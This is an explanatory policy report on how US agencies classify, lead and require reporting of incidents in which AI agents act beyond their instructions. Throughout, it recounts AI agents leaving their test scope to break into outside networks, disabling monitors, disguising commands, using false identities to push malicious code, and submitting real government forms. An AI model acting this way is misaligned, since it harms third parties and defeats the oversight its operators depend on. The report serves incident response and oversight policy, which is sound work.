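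When a test agent enters a third party's network without authority, the network's owner has a cybersecurity incident, whatever the agent's instructions were. The agent's operator has a control incident if the agent left the scope of its test without being instructed to, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The operator's side is harder to classify after a mistake like the one in Anthropic's tests, where the instructions described an offline simulation but the machines were online. An agent told to attack a simulated company may reach a real one while doing what it was told. Whether its actions were uninstructed then depends on what the instruction covered.

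Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives the example of a purchasing agent that is allowed to compare offers but not place an order. If it places one without instruction, it breaks a limit on its task. The agencies list unauthorized financial transactions among their examples, so this is a control incident if the payment is significant. If the agent used a payment account it already had access to, it probably did not endanger any information or system. The company then has to check whether the order broke the law, a security policy or an acceptable use policy. If the agent had taken a colleague's card details to pay, the harm test would apply too.

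If the agent was allowed to place orders and bought the wrong part because it misread a catalog, the mistake may be expensive, but it is probably neither a cyber incident nor a control incident. NIST's planned update of its main guide could cover such mistakes, since MeriTalk reported that the agency is considering a separate part for harm without a cyberattack. Slides by In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, list other unintentional failures, including discrimination and data drift, in which the data a model receives stop resembling the data it learned from.

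If an agent tries to reach a forbidden internet address and a filter stops it, the attempt is normally a near-miss, provided it presented a real risk of a control incident. The statute has no separate category for near-misses and treats an imminent threat as an incident, so the same attempt could be a full incident under the statute.

An event can be a control incident even when the agent fails to reach its goal. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. A Eurasia Review article discusses the episode as a near-miss because it caused no known harm. It looks more like a control incident under the agencies' definition, which requires a breached limit rather than harm, because the agent had already contacted an outsider under false identities.

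### Severity scores

NIST, NSA and CISA have not published a severity scale for control incidents. They leave scoring to future work but name two factors that could matter, without giving levels or weights: what an agent did without instruction and the degree of impact on internal or external systems. In the meantime, they advise each operator to set its own indicators, criteria and scoring for control incidents and near-misses.

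The lack of a severity scale also affects classification, because an agent's actions must be "significant" to count as a control incident and the definition includes no measure of significance. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the new definitions to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. An insurer and a developer could then disagree about whether an event was a control incident. The agencies also note that some of their practices may apply only at certain severity levels, which an operator cannot determine without a scale.

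On OpenAI's own scale, only the top level, P0, immediately pages the security team, according to Help Net Security. Neither of the monitoring cases was rated P0, and OpenAI's systems did not automatically stop either run. The agencies' two factors support different conclusions here, because there was no known impact on outsiders, but an agent that disables a monitor can make its next actions harder to notice. OpenAI had also seen several cases in which an agent launched new work with monitoring turned off.

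In March 2024, even the federal severity ratings for ordinary cyberattacks were under revision. CISA (2024) was working on a new way to evaluate and communicate the severity of specific incidents, which it considered a prerequisite for a national cybersecurity alert system.

Until a common scale exists, operators can record the facts needed to score an event later. An article in Eurasia Review proposes recording the agent's original assignment and tools, the action it attempted or completed beyond that assignment, any effect on third parties, and the evidence for the classification. It also proposes keeping what investigators observed separate from their guesses about what the agent intended.

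## Deciding which agency leads

Once officials know what kind of incident they have, they need to decide which agency leads. For major cyberattacks, Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), which President Obama issued on 26 July 2016, has three agencies each lead one part of the response at the same time. This works well when the attacker and the victim are separate organizations and the attacker is nobody's partner. It is harder to apply when an AI developer's agent breaks into another company.

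### How PPD-41 divides the work

The three parts are asset response, threat response and intelligence support. Asset responders give the organization under attack technical help, such as finding how the intruder got in and limiting the damage, and they warn others with the same weakness. Threat responders investigate the attack, which involves collecting evidence, identifying who is responsible and disrupting them. Intelligence support gives both groups what the intelligence agencies know about the attacker. DHS and the FBI publicly compared a cyber incident to arson, with asset responders as the firefighters and threat responders as the investigators who find out who lit the fire, according to Government Technology's *Presidential Policy Directive PPD 41 United States Cyber Incident*.

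According to Dark Reading's *Obama Issues Federal Government Policy For Cyberattack Response*, DHS leads asset response, the FBI and the investigative task force it works with lead threat response, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. CISA, which became a full agency in 2018, now handles asset response for DHS.

In the hospital example, CISA could help the hospital find the remote-control program on its computers while the FBI traced whoever built the forged login page. Intelligence analysts could check whether a foreign government had used the same program before. But a payroll theft at one hospital would normally be too small for the special coordination in PPD-41, which is for "significant" cyber incidents that could harm national security, foreign relations or the economy, among other interests.

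The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) provides for two coordinating groups for a significant incident. The Cyber Response Group handles policy and consists of senior officials from across the government, chaired by a White House official. A Cyber Unified Coordination Group forms for one incident and runs the joint response. It divides up tasks, passes information among the agencies and keeps their public statements consistent. Its members include the agency responsible for the affected industry, such as the Treasury for banks or the Department of Health and Human Services for hospitals. When this group dissolves, the chair of the Cyber Response Group orders a review of its work, due within 30 days.

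Government networks have their own rules. The Secretary of Defense manages incidents on the military's network, and the Director of National Intelligence manages those on the intelligence agencies' networks. A civilian agency decides for itself when to restart an affected system. If the incident has hit several agencies or services to the public, the budget office and the agencies leading the response must first give it a written recommendation, but the affected agency still decides. This rule suits an agency attacked by an outsider, but it is less clear when one agency's AI agent breaks into another agency's database. The database would be the affected system, and the rule doesn't make clear who would decide whether the agent could run again.

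### Whether the directive and the national plan still apply

PPD-41 also required DHS to write a national plan, which became the National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016. The plan describes how federal agencies, companies, state and local governments and foreign partners work together in a cyber incident. CISA's draft replacement, the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2025), is still based on PPD-41.

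Both documents are probably still in force, but the evidence is more than a year old. In August 2025, CISA described the plan as an application of PPD-41 and listed the draft as closed for public comment. It is unconfirmed whether the agency has issued a final version. If it has not, officials still have the 2016 plan, which predates AI agents.

In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on national security systems, the government's classified and military computers, that rescinded two older directives by name. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* does not list PPD-41 as one of them. That is weak evidence that PPD-41 is still in effect, since the memorandum dealt with a narrower subject. The memorandum also confirmed that the NSA director recommends how to respond to incidents on those systems and can issue emergency directives to the agencies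 that run them.

Who chairs the Cyber Response Group is less certain. The annex gives the role to the president's cybersecurity coordinator or "an equivalent successor". On 25 November 2026 the White House announced that it would reorganize its cyber teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, and fold the Office of the National Cyber Director into the new structure. It gave no completion date, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*. An official facing a significant incident during the reorganization would first have to find out who convenes the group.

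### When the developer's own agent is the attacker

PPD-41 covers the victim's side of an agent attack fairly well. In July 2026 Hugging Face could have asked CISA for technical help, and it did report the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI's position was more complicated because it was the source of the attack, held most of the evidence and could have become a suspect.

As the source of the agents, a developer can stop them, which no victim can do. CISA's usual work on the victim's network would keep the agents out of one company but leave them free to try another. CISA would therefore want to ask the developer at once which agents were still running and where else they had been, since only the developer could answer.

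The developer also holds evidence that the FBI usually has to hunt for. After an ordinary intrusion, investigators may spend months linking the attack to a person, then need a foreign government's help to get that person's records. In July, the agents' messages, the monitoring alerts and the research model were all on OpenAI's systems. A company in that position could hand them over in days, but it could also delay or choose what to show. The FBI can go to court for records, but it has to know which ones to request. METR had to accept OpenAI's terms for its own study. Its president, Chris Painter, told Congress that METR had investigated at OpenAI's invitation and that nondisclosure agreements limited what its researchers could discuss (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

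Whether a developer would be a suspect depends on what its staff did. Computer crime law generally punishes people who break in on purpose, and in a control incident nobody told the agent to break in. Investigators could still ask what the company knew beforehand. OpenAI staff had noticed forbidden internet access in May, and testing continued. Whether the FBI ever regarded OpenAI as a suspect is unconfirmed. The company was also a victim in a sense, since agents attacked its own network on 19 July.

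These roles conflict. CISA needs quick, frank answers to stop the agents, but a lawyer whose client may face charges will usually advise saying as little as possible. The coordination group would have the same problem, because the annex requires it to protect law enforcement investigations as well as sensitive company information. Its members might therefore have to keep facts from a developer whose help they need. The annex allows companies to take part in a response "when appropriate", but gives no test for deciding when that includes a company that may face charges.

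One solution would be for CISA and the FBI to contact the developer separately. CISA would ask only for what it needed to stop the agents and protect other victims, the FBI would collect evidence, and the two would agree in advance on what CISA could pass on to the FBI. This would not remove the conflict, because some facts matter to both. For example, knowing when an alert reached the developer's staff would help CISA work out how far the agents got and help the FBI work out what the company knew.

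Sometimes nobody knows who the operator is. In a letter of 17 November that the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote that major US banks have reported unauthorized AI agents getting into customer accounts, and that in some cases the banks can't tell whether the customer sent the agent. Here the usual order of work applies again. The bank shuts the agent out, the Treasury joins if the incident is significant, and the FBI has to identify the operator before anyone can ask the operator to stop.

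PPD-41 also leaves some control incidents without a lead agency. The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) lists malfunction and human error alongside malicious activity as dangers to networks, so an incident can fall within its concerns without a human attacker. But the directive is about cyber incidents. If an AI agent cancels a hospital's deliveries by telephone and no computer system is in danger, PPD-41 does not settle which agency should respond, however serious the consequences.

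### The bodies that now claim a part

Six federal bodies now have some claim to a role when an AI agent causes an incident. The table lists each body's public job and its most likely role in an incident. Only CISA's and the FBI's roles follow from PPD-41.

| Body | Public job | Likely part in an agent incident | Open problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Helps civilian agencies and infrastructure operators defend their networks | Technical help for the victim | Heavy staff losses |
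| FBI | Investigates computer crime | Evidence and attribution | May need help from the company it is investigating |
| Justice Department task force | Coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI | Preventing investigations from colliding | Guidance on prosecution still to come |
| CAISSI | Tests AI models and develops voluntary standards | Advice on how the model behaves | No known duty to respond |
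| NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center | Security of AI systems | Advice on classified and military systems | Duties in an incident unconfirmed |
| White House Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates federal dealings with AI companies and others | Coordination at the political level | No public rule on when it steps in |

The Justice Department announced its Super Intelligence Task Force, which includes the FBI, on 5 November under a memorandum dated 13 October. The task force sorts out overlaps between investigations by different parts of the department and by US attorneys' offices, and recommends enforcement priorities, MeriTalk reported. This could spare a developer competing demands from several prosecutors. The task force will also write guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct involving AI and on judging companies' compliance measures, which should give developers a better idea of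 when an AI agent's break-in could lead to charges against them.

The task force is also the department's main contact with the White House force. That makes sense for coordination, but developers may wonder whether prosecutors will learn what they tell the White House. The memorandum's published outline does not settle this.

CAISI probably has the most relevant technical knowledge of any civilian body because it is the administration's main center for testing AI models. Its staff might recognize a behavior from earlier tests or suggest what an agent would try next. However, companies submit their models voluntarily, and testing models before release is different from handling an emergency.

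The NSA is also reorganizing. According to a news report quoted in RedState's *NSA to Undergo Massive, 'Aggressive' Restructuring to Focus on China and AI* (2026), the agency plans five new internal organizations, including one for AI and one for cybersecurity, and expects them to be fully working by mid-January 2027. The Super Intelligence Security Center's place in the new structure is unconfirmed.

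Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its job is to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with infrastructure organizations, AI companies and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). "Engagement" could include incident response or could mean only meetings and agreements. The chair, Jay Clayton, is also Director of National Intelligence. In November he began temporarily leading the White House cyber office as well, while the nominee, Kirsten Davies, seeks Senate confirmation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*).

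Clayton therefore oversees intelligence support, the White House's AI coordination and its cyber office. This could save time in an emergency, since he could make decisions that would otherwise require agreement among several officials. But these posts do not put him in charge of CISA or the FBI, which have the two most important jobs in the first hours of an incident. The arrangement is also temporary, and if an AI incident came during a foreign crisis, much would have to wait for him.

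### CISA's losses and its place in the White House force

CISA would have to help the victims of an agent attack with far fewer people than it once had. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reports that, according to figures from a congressional hearing on 19 November 2026, the agency had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, when Trump took office. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* puts the earlier workforce at 3,732 positions, so the drop is between a quarter and a third. The administration wanted a smaller agency. Its fiscal 2026 budget request would have cut 1,083 positions, and officials argued that CISA should concentrate on defending federal networks and critical infrastructure.

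The losses affected some of the skills an AI incident would require. Cybersecurity Dive reported in June that many key AI security experts had left. *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same*, a February CyberScoop article, reported that CISA had also effectively closed the division that worked with companies, foreign governments, and state and local officials. Responders call those contacts when an AI agent moves from one organization to another. Organizations that used to go to CISA were turning to consultants and industry alliances instead.

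A funding gap can shrink the agency further at short notice. During a partial government shutdown in March 2026, acting director Nick Andersen told a hearing that 60% of the staff were on furlough, as Semafor's *Hackers hit Patel email while cyber defenses weakened by shutdown* reported. The rest could do little except respond to imminent threats.

CISA is hiring again. In June it planned to fill 329 critical positions and expected to make about 180 tentative offers that month, according to Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026). By late November it had added more than 200 people, and the White House had waived limits on hiring and expected more than 400 others in the coming months. The White House did not say how large CISA would then be. Assuming nobody else leaves, another 400 hires would put CISA about 600 below its earlier size if the shortfall of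 nearly 1,000 already accounts for the 200 new employees, or about 400 below if it does not. Recruitment is also slow, with about 250 prospective employees waiting for security clearances in September.

Besides its problems with money and staff, CISA also seems to have lost influence. In May, two people familiar with the matter told Axios that the agency had a backseat role in the response to AI hacking threats (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). Andersen had joined early White House calls with technology companies, but one of the two said he had little effect on the process. CISA had no visible part in the Super Intelligence Force when Trump announced it in October, and Geller found the same a month later.

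Whether the administration has explained this absence is unconfirmed. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston gave its closest public answer, a general one, in the conservative outlet Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026). She told the outlet that the administration was taking a "whole-of-government approach" to cyber defense and named the force as part of it. In June, Andersen had insisted that CISA was ready to play a leading role in carrying out Trump's executive order on AI security.

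CISA has been absent from public discussion, but the force may not have shut it out. The agency helped write the October practices on control incidents and helps run the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, and its staff may be advising the force in private. But infrastructure operators can't see private advice, so an operator who needs help with an AI agent might reasonably wonder whether to call CISA or the White House.

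### Proposals for a clearer lead

Several proposals would reassign responsibilities in response to shortages of technical knowledge in government, intelligence shared with AI companies, and protection for the AI industry.

CAISI is the favored agency for technical knowledge. In November 2025, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, written by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, recommended making the center the lead agency for AI risks and funding it accordingly. Their main reason was that a handful of companies hold most of the expertise on advanced AI. Officials are in a weak position if they have to ask the developer that caused an incident what its agent can do.

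The CNAS plan calls for a working group under the White House science office and the National Security Council to coordinate policy on AI and national security, and for AI companies to help CISA revise its playbooks. It does not put CAISSI in command of incident response. It also includes AI developers in the planned AI-ISAC, joint exercises and a system for reviewing incidents. PPD-41 already requires such a review, but only after a coordination group has formed, so the CNAS proposal would add most for smaller incidents. The Super Intelligence Force now does some of the work proposed for the working group, under the intelligence director instead of the two White House offices.

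Cantwell, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, also want to build on CAISSI. They wrote to Clayton and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 13 October, asking that the center lead work on standards for AI safety and security, including protections against agents escaping from test environments. They wanted CAISSI, the national laboratories and the Energy Department to become federal test sites, with universities and independent evaluators taking part. The senators cited reports that hundreds of incidents, and possibly tens of thousands, had gone on for months without OpenAI's staff noticing.

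More independent testing would make the government less dependent on a developer's invitation, the weakness Painter described. It would require money and specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. Companies now cooperate with CAISSI voluntarily, and they might become more guarded if it also had a leading role after their failures. Standards mostly help before an incident. The October letter, as Johnson describes it, is about preventing and finding dangerous behavior and leaves the division of work during an emergency largely unchanged.

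*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI threat fusion center to address the shortage of shared intelligence. A fusion center brings together information that different organizations hold separately. AI companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while the government has secret information about who is trying to misuse such models. Hersman argues that neither side can judge the danger alone. She cites the June 2026 dispute in which the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for more than two weeks. She calls the process a "pickup game" in which officials and the company made up rules as they went along.

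Her other reason is that the next serious threat may be biological. Companies and agencies already have channels for sharing information about cyberattacks, but in her account none exists for biological risks from AI. A center limited to cyber threats would soon be too narrow. The main obstacles are that company staff would need access to classified information and that, as Hersman herself says, trust between companies and agencies is low.

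A fusion center would strengthen the intelligence part of PPD-41. It would do less for an incident like the one at Hugging Face, because Hersman is concerned with people who misuse AI models, and no hostile government was behind the agents in that incident. The useful information was in OpenAI's logs. A center where developers reported strange agent behavior as well as misuse might have put the two companies in touch sooner, but only if someone at OpenAI had reported the warning signs.

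In August 2026, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as the lead agency for its cybersecurity, according to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026). The sector would include AI models, data centers, specialized chips and the companies that run them. The government currently recognizes 16 sectors, including energy and finance. Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, who wrote the proposal, argue that because many of these sectors now rely on a few AI models, one attack could spread across several sectors at once. They chose CISA because it already manages eight sectors and is used to handling problems that affect more than one.

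Designation as critical infrastructure would give AI companies federal services, often free, such as incident response help and threat intelligence. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, told Johnson that the most advanced models would probably count as critical infrastructure one day, either in a new sector or within an existing one such as information technology. DHS was already responsible for the information technology sector under the 2016 annex, so an AI developer may gain less from a new label than the proposal suggests. Hayden also expected agencies to fight over any formal lead role in AI security. CISA would also take on a large and demanding industry before it had replaced the staff it lost.

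A more basic problem is that critical infrastructure status exists to protect an industry. That status would help if someone stole a developer's model or attacked its data center. If the developer's agent attacked a hospital, CISA would have to assist the hospital while remaining a partner of the company responsible, and the FBI would still have to investigate that company.

In their November letter, Cantwell and Rounds asked the Super Intelligence Force for a plan that would assign agency responsibilities, set milestones and state what resources and authorities the agencies need. NIST would write security standards for AI agents used in cyber defense, and CISA would help infrastructure operators adopt defensive AI tools. The senators were concerned with software flaws and cyber defense, but the same plan could also cover a developer that has lost control of its agents. The plan could leave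 PPD-41 in place, but it would need to specify which agency calls the developer, which of the developer's answers may go to the FBI, and who takes charge when no computer system is in danger.

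## Notifying the government

Agencies can respond only to incidents they know about, and as of December 2026, few organizations are legally required to report them. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from its May workshop, defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and others. Three state AI laws, a set of voluntary federal practices and a federal cyber law cover reporting, but the cyber law's main requirement has not taken effect.

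### The 72-hour rule for critical infrastructure

In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which requires CISA to write a reporting rule. CISA published a proposal in April 2024, missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the review was still pending on 10 November. It is unconfirmed whether CISA has issued the rule since. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

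Under the rule, a company would have to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened. It would have 24 hours to report a ransom payment and would have to send updates as it learned more. A company could skip the report to CISA if it had already told another federal agency that has a sharing agreement with CISA. CISA estimates that the 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organizations in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. Many commenters wanted a narrower scope, so the final number may be lower.

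Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, and the rule may well cover large AI developers, but it would not cover much of what their agents do. A reportable incident has to "actually" endanger information or a system and have a substantial effect, such as a major loss of data or a serious disruption. CIRCIA's definition leaves out imminent threats and violations of security policy, which the general federal definition includes. The rule would therefore not require developers to report a near-miss, or an agent that switched off its own monitor without endangering any data.

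The duty to report also falls on the company that experiences the incident. If a developer's AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital has to report it, even though the developer may be the only one who knows. The hospital's 72 hours don't begin until it has reason to believe an incident happened.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require incident reporting for the most advanced AI models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws make the developer responsible for reporting, which CIRCIA does not, but California's law applies to very few incidents.

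As Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law counts four kinds of event:

- someone steals or alters a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
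- a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, results in harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such behavior

Neither the attack on Hugging Face nor the Medicare breach is known to have injured anyone, so deception is the only remaining ground for requiring a report to California. Some of the Hugging Face agents disguised commands, but OpenAI could have argued that this did not raise the risk of a catastrophe. California might therefore have received no report of the attack, which is the best-documented control incident so far.

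New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced that developers would have to tell the state within 72 hours of determining that an incident had occurred. She described the law as building on California's, so it may exclude many of the same events. The reporting trigger, deadline and recipient under Illinois's SB 315 are unconfirmed.

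All three laws could be short-lived. A Senate draft bill would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Unless the bill also created a federal reporting duty, developers would be required to report less than they are now.

### What the October practices ask developers to do

The ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October cover the developer's side more fully, but they are voluntary. The last three deal with reporting.

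**Affected parties (practice 8).** Operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including systems used only to reach the final target. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that operators should give those parties' responders timelines and transcripts. Hugging Face had to work out from its own logs which credentials the agents held, which these records would have shown.

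Under practice 9, operators should first meet any legal duty to report to CISA and law enforcement, then voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center about control incidents and near-misses. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. An ordinary breach report covers how an intruder got in, which would not help CAISSI judge whether other agents might take the same unauthorized actions.

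**The public (practice 10).** Operators should publish details where appropriate, and "as early as feasible", in the wording quoted by The Vanguard USA.

Neither account of the practices mentions a fixed number of days for notifying the government. A developer could wait a month to finish its investigation, much as OpenAI did after documenting the Medicare breach, and still claim to have followed the practices.

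Notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. The TechRadar contributor advises companies to put notification terms in their contracts with every agent vendor and to make sure developers can find the right contact. The contract terms would help an agent's customers, but Hugging Face was attacked by agents it had not bought. A security address that someone reads at night and on weekends is more useful to organizations in that position. The contributor says victims can make their own reports to CISA, law enforcement and their sector's channels.

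### The White House force and Congress

In October the State Department learned of a control incident involving one of its websites. Anthropic had given a model a practice copy of a government form to fill in. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's site and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic reported the episode itself, but a law that covered only compromised systems would not have required the report.

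The White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The article found no stated penalty or way of checking compliance. The force warned, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

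About a week later, the October practices described reports to CAISSI and the NSA as voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with the White House task force's statement. A task force statement does not create a legal duty on its own, so the practices are probably the better guide to what the law requires. A developer that sells to the government may still decide that it is unwise to ignore the task force.

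At its first formal meeting, the force assigned Emil Michael to design a process for developers to report incidents to federal officials. On 4 November he promised a list of all the laws that apply to American AI developers within "the next week or two", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. It is unconfirmed whether the force has published it. The administration's statement on his 12 November update about national reporting standards, as CNA reported it, gave no deadline, recipient or definition of a reportable incident. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) lists the commitments in the accord that AI companies signed with Trump in September as internal controls, internal teams, outside auditors and an oversight board, with no promise to report incidents to the government.

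Several proposals in Congress would create a duty to report:

- **S. 5601**, from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, covers companies with at least $100 million in Defense Department contracts for AI that either spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. They would have 72 hours to report anything that poses an acute national security risk, and the department would have seven days to inform the armed services committees, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).
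- **A House bill** of 25 June would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Reporting that a model can break into networks is different from reporting that it has done so, and the bill's deadlines are unconfirmed.
- **A draft backed by Anthropic** would have independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, report to it within 72 hours. The danger would have to be very large, with more than 50 people killed or injured or $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. An evaluator might be franker than the developer, but break-ins like those of 2026 would fall far below the threshold.

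Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again. Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, so a bill may need enough votes to override a veto. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin sees tentative signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress could win that many votes, with support from both parties.

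### A proposal for notice within 24 hours

The most detailed plan for a federal notification duty predates the 2026 incidents. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, March 2025) proposed a mandatory three-phase system limited to the gravest threats. Ortega worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior.

In the preparatory phase, a developer writes a "national security case" before releasing a model, which is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. One claim might be that the model cannot help someone without security training attack a power grid. An incident is "any event which weakens a claim" in the case. If the developer later finds a customer using the model to attack a substation, the claim is in doubt and the developer has to report the incident.

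Ortega prefers this to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition of a serious hazard, which covers events that "could plausibly" lead to serious harm. Staff on call at night may not know whether an attack on a water plant could plausibly endanger the country, but they can more easily check the event against claims their company has already written down.

The rapid response phase starts when the developer discovers an incident. The developer has to notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest, through a telephone line or inbox monitored around the clock. The first report needs only a short account of the incident, its effects and what the developer has done in response. The agency then coordinates containment if the danger is still spreading.

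In the last phase, which Ortega calls hardening defenses, the agency investigates the cause. It could demand documents and access to the model, and it could order every relevant developer to fix the weakness, including those that had no incident.

Ortega takes each part from an industry where accidents can kill thousands of people. Nuclear plants must notify their regulator within one to 24 hours, depending on severity. In 2024 a plant had to report that a backup containment structure had been out of order for eight hours, although nothing suggested a meltdown. Airlines must report accidents immediately. Laboratories have 24 hours to tell the National Institutes of Health that a genetically modified organism has escaped containment, even if nobody is likely to fall ill. The investigations have also led to new rules. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the nuclear regulator stationed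 at least two of its inspectors at every plant.

The laboratory rule most closely matches the events of 2026, because an agent that leaves its sandbox has escaped containment. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to report within a day of noticing its agents' forbidden internet access in May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

Ortega's own plan would not have required that report, because it covers only models released to the public. Ortega suggests that developers could also write national security cases for internal use, but does not develop the idea. Ortega also acknowledges that developers could reduce the number of incidents they have to report by making fewer claims. To prevent this, the paper suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But it does not say how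 much evidence it takes to "weaken" a broad claim, which brings back some of the guesswork Ortega wanted to remove.

The comparison with other industries has limits. Nuclear regulators license a small number of plants and know how a cooling system fails. A single AI developer may start billions of runs, and nobody yet has a comparable understanding of which failures matter.

### One break-in and its clocks

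Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased agent against simulated companies. On day 0 the agent reaches the internet, logs in to a large freight company with a stolen password and copies shipping records. Nobody is hurt, and the freight company doesn't notice the break-in. On day 5 the developer discovers it while reviewing transcripts and calls the freight company that afternoon.

The freight company is publicly traded and carries cargo for the military. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* describes the existing duties of such companies. Cleared defense contractors must report cyber incidents to the Defense Department within 72 hours, and public companies must file a disclosure within four days (business days, under the securities rules) of determining that an incident is material. The table assumes that the CIRCIA rule and the RAISE Act are both in effect in the form now expected.

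| Recipient | Who reports | Clock | What the recipient learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight company | Developer (voluntary) | No deadline; day 5 here | What the agent did, when, and with which password |
| CISA | Freight company | Starts on day 5 if the incident is substantial; due day 8 | Which systems the intruder entered and what it took |
| Defense Department | Freight company | Starts on day 5 if contract rules cover the incident; due day 8 | The same, and any risk to military data |
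| Investors | Freight company | Starts only if the company finds the incident material | The effect on the business |
| White House force | Developer | "Immediately", so day 5; no known penalty | Unconfirmed, since no process is public |
| CAISSI and NSA | Developer (voluntary) | None | The agent's uninstructed actions and a possible explanation |
| California | Developer | 15 days, so day 20, but probably never starts | Probably nothing |
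| New York | Developer | 72 hours, so day 8, but probably never starts | Probably nothing |
| Illinois | Developer | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Almost everything here depends on the developer's telephone call to the freight company, which no federal rule in the table requires. If the developer says nothing, the freight company has no reason to believe there was an incident, and none of its reporting periods begin. If the developer waits 12 weeks, about as long as OpenAI took to notify Services Australia, the freight company's report to CISA is due three days after the call, so the company can still report on time.

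Even with a prompt call, the government receives the information in two parts. CISA receives a report of a stolen password and missing records, which looks like an ordinary theft unless the freight company passes on what the developer told it. CAISSI may receive a report of an agent that left its test. Someone has to compare the two reports to see that they describe the same event.

The developer could also have to report under CIRCIA if the agent took over one of the developer's own servers, as happened at OpenAI. That report would be due on day 8 too, but it would describe the developer's server and might not mention the freight company. If enacted, S. 5601 would also require the developer to tell the Defense Department by day 8, provided the developer were a large Pentagon supplier and the break-in posed an acute national security risk. Ortega's 24-hour deadline would not apply, because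 the agent was unreleased. If Congress extended Ortega's plan to testing, the report would be due on day 6.

Until the CIRCIA rule takes effect, the freight company can choose whether to tell CISA. It might not have to report what happened inside its network to any civilian federal agency.

### The price of early notice

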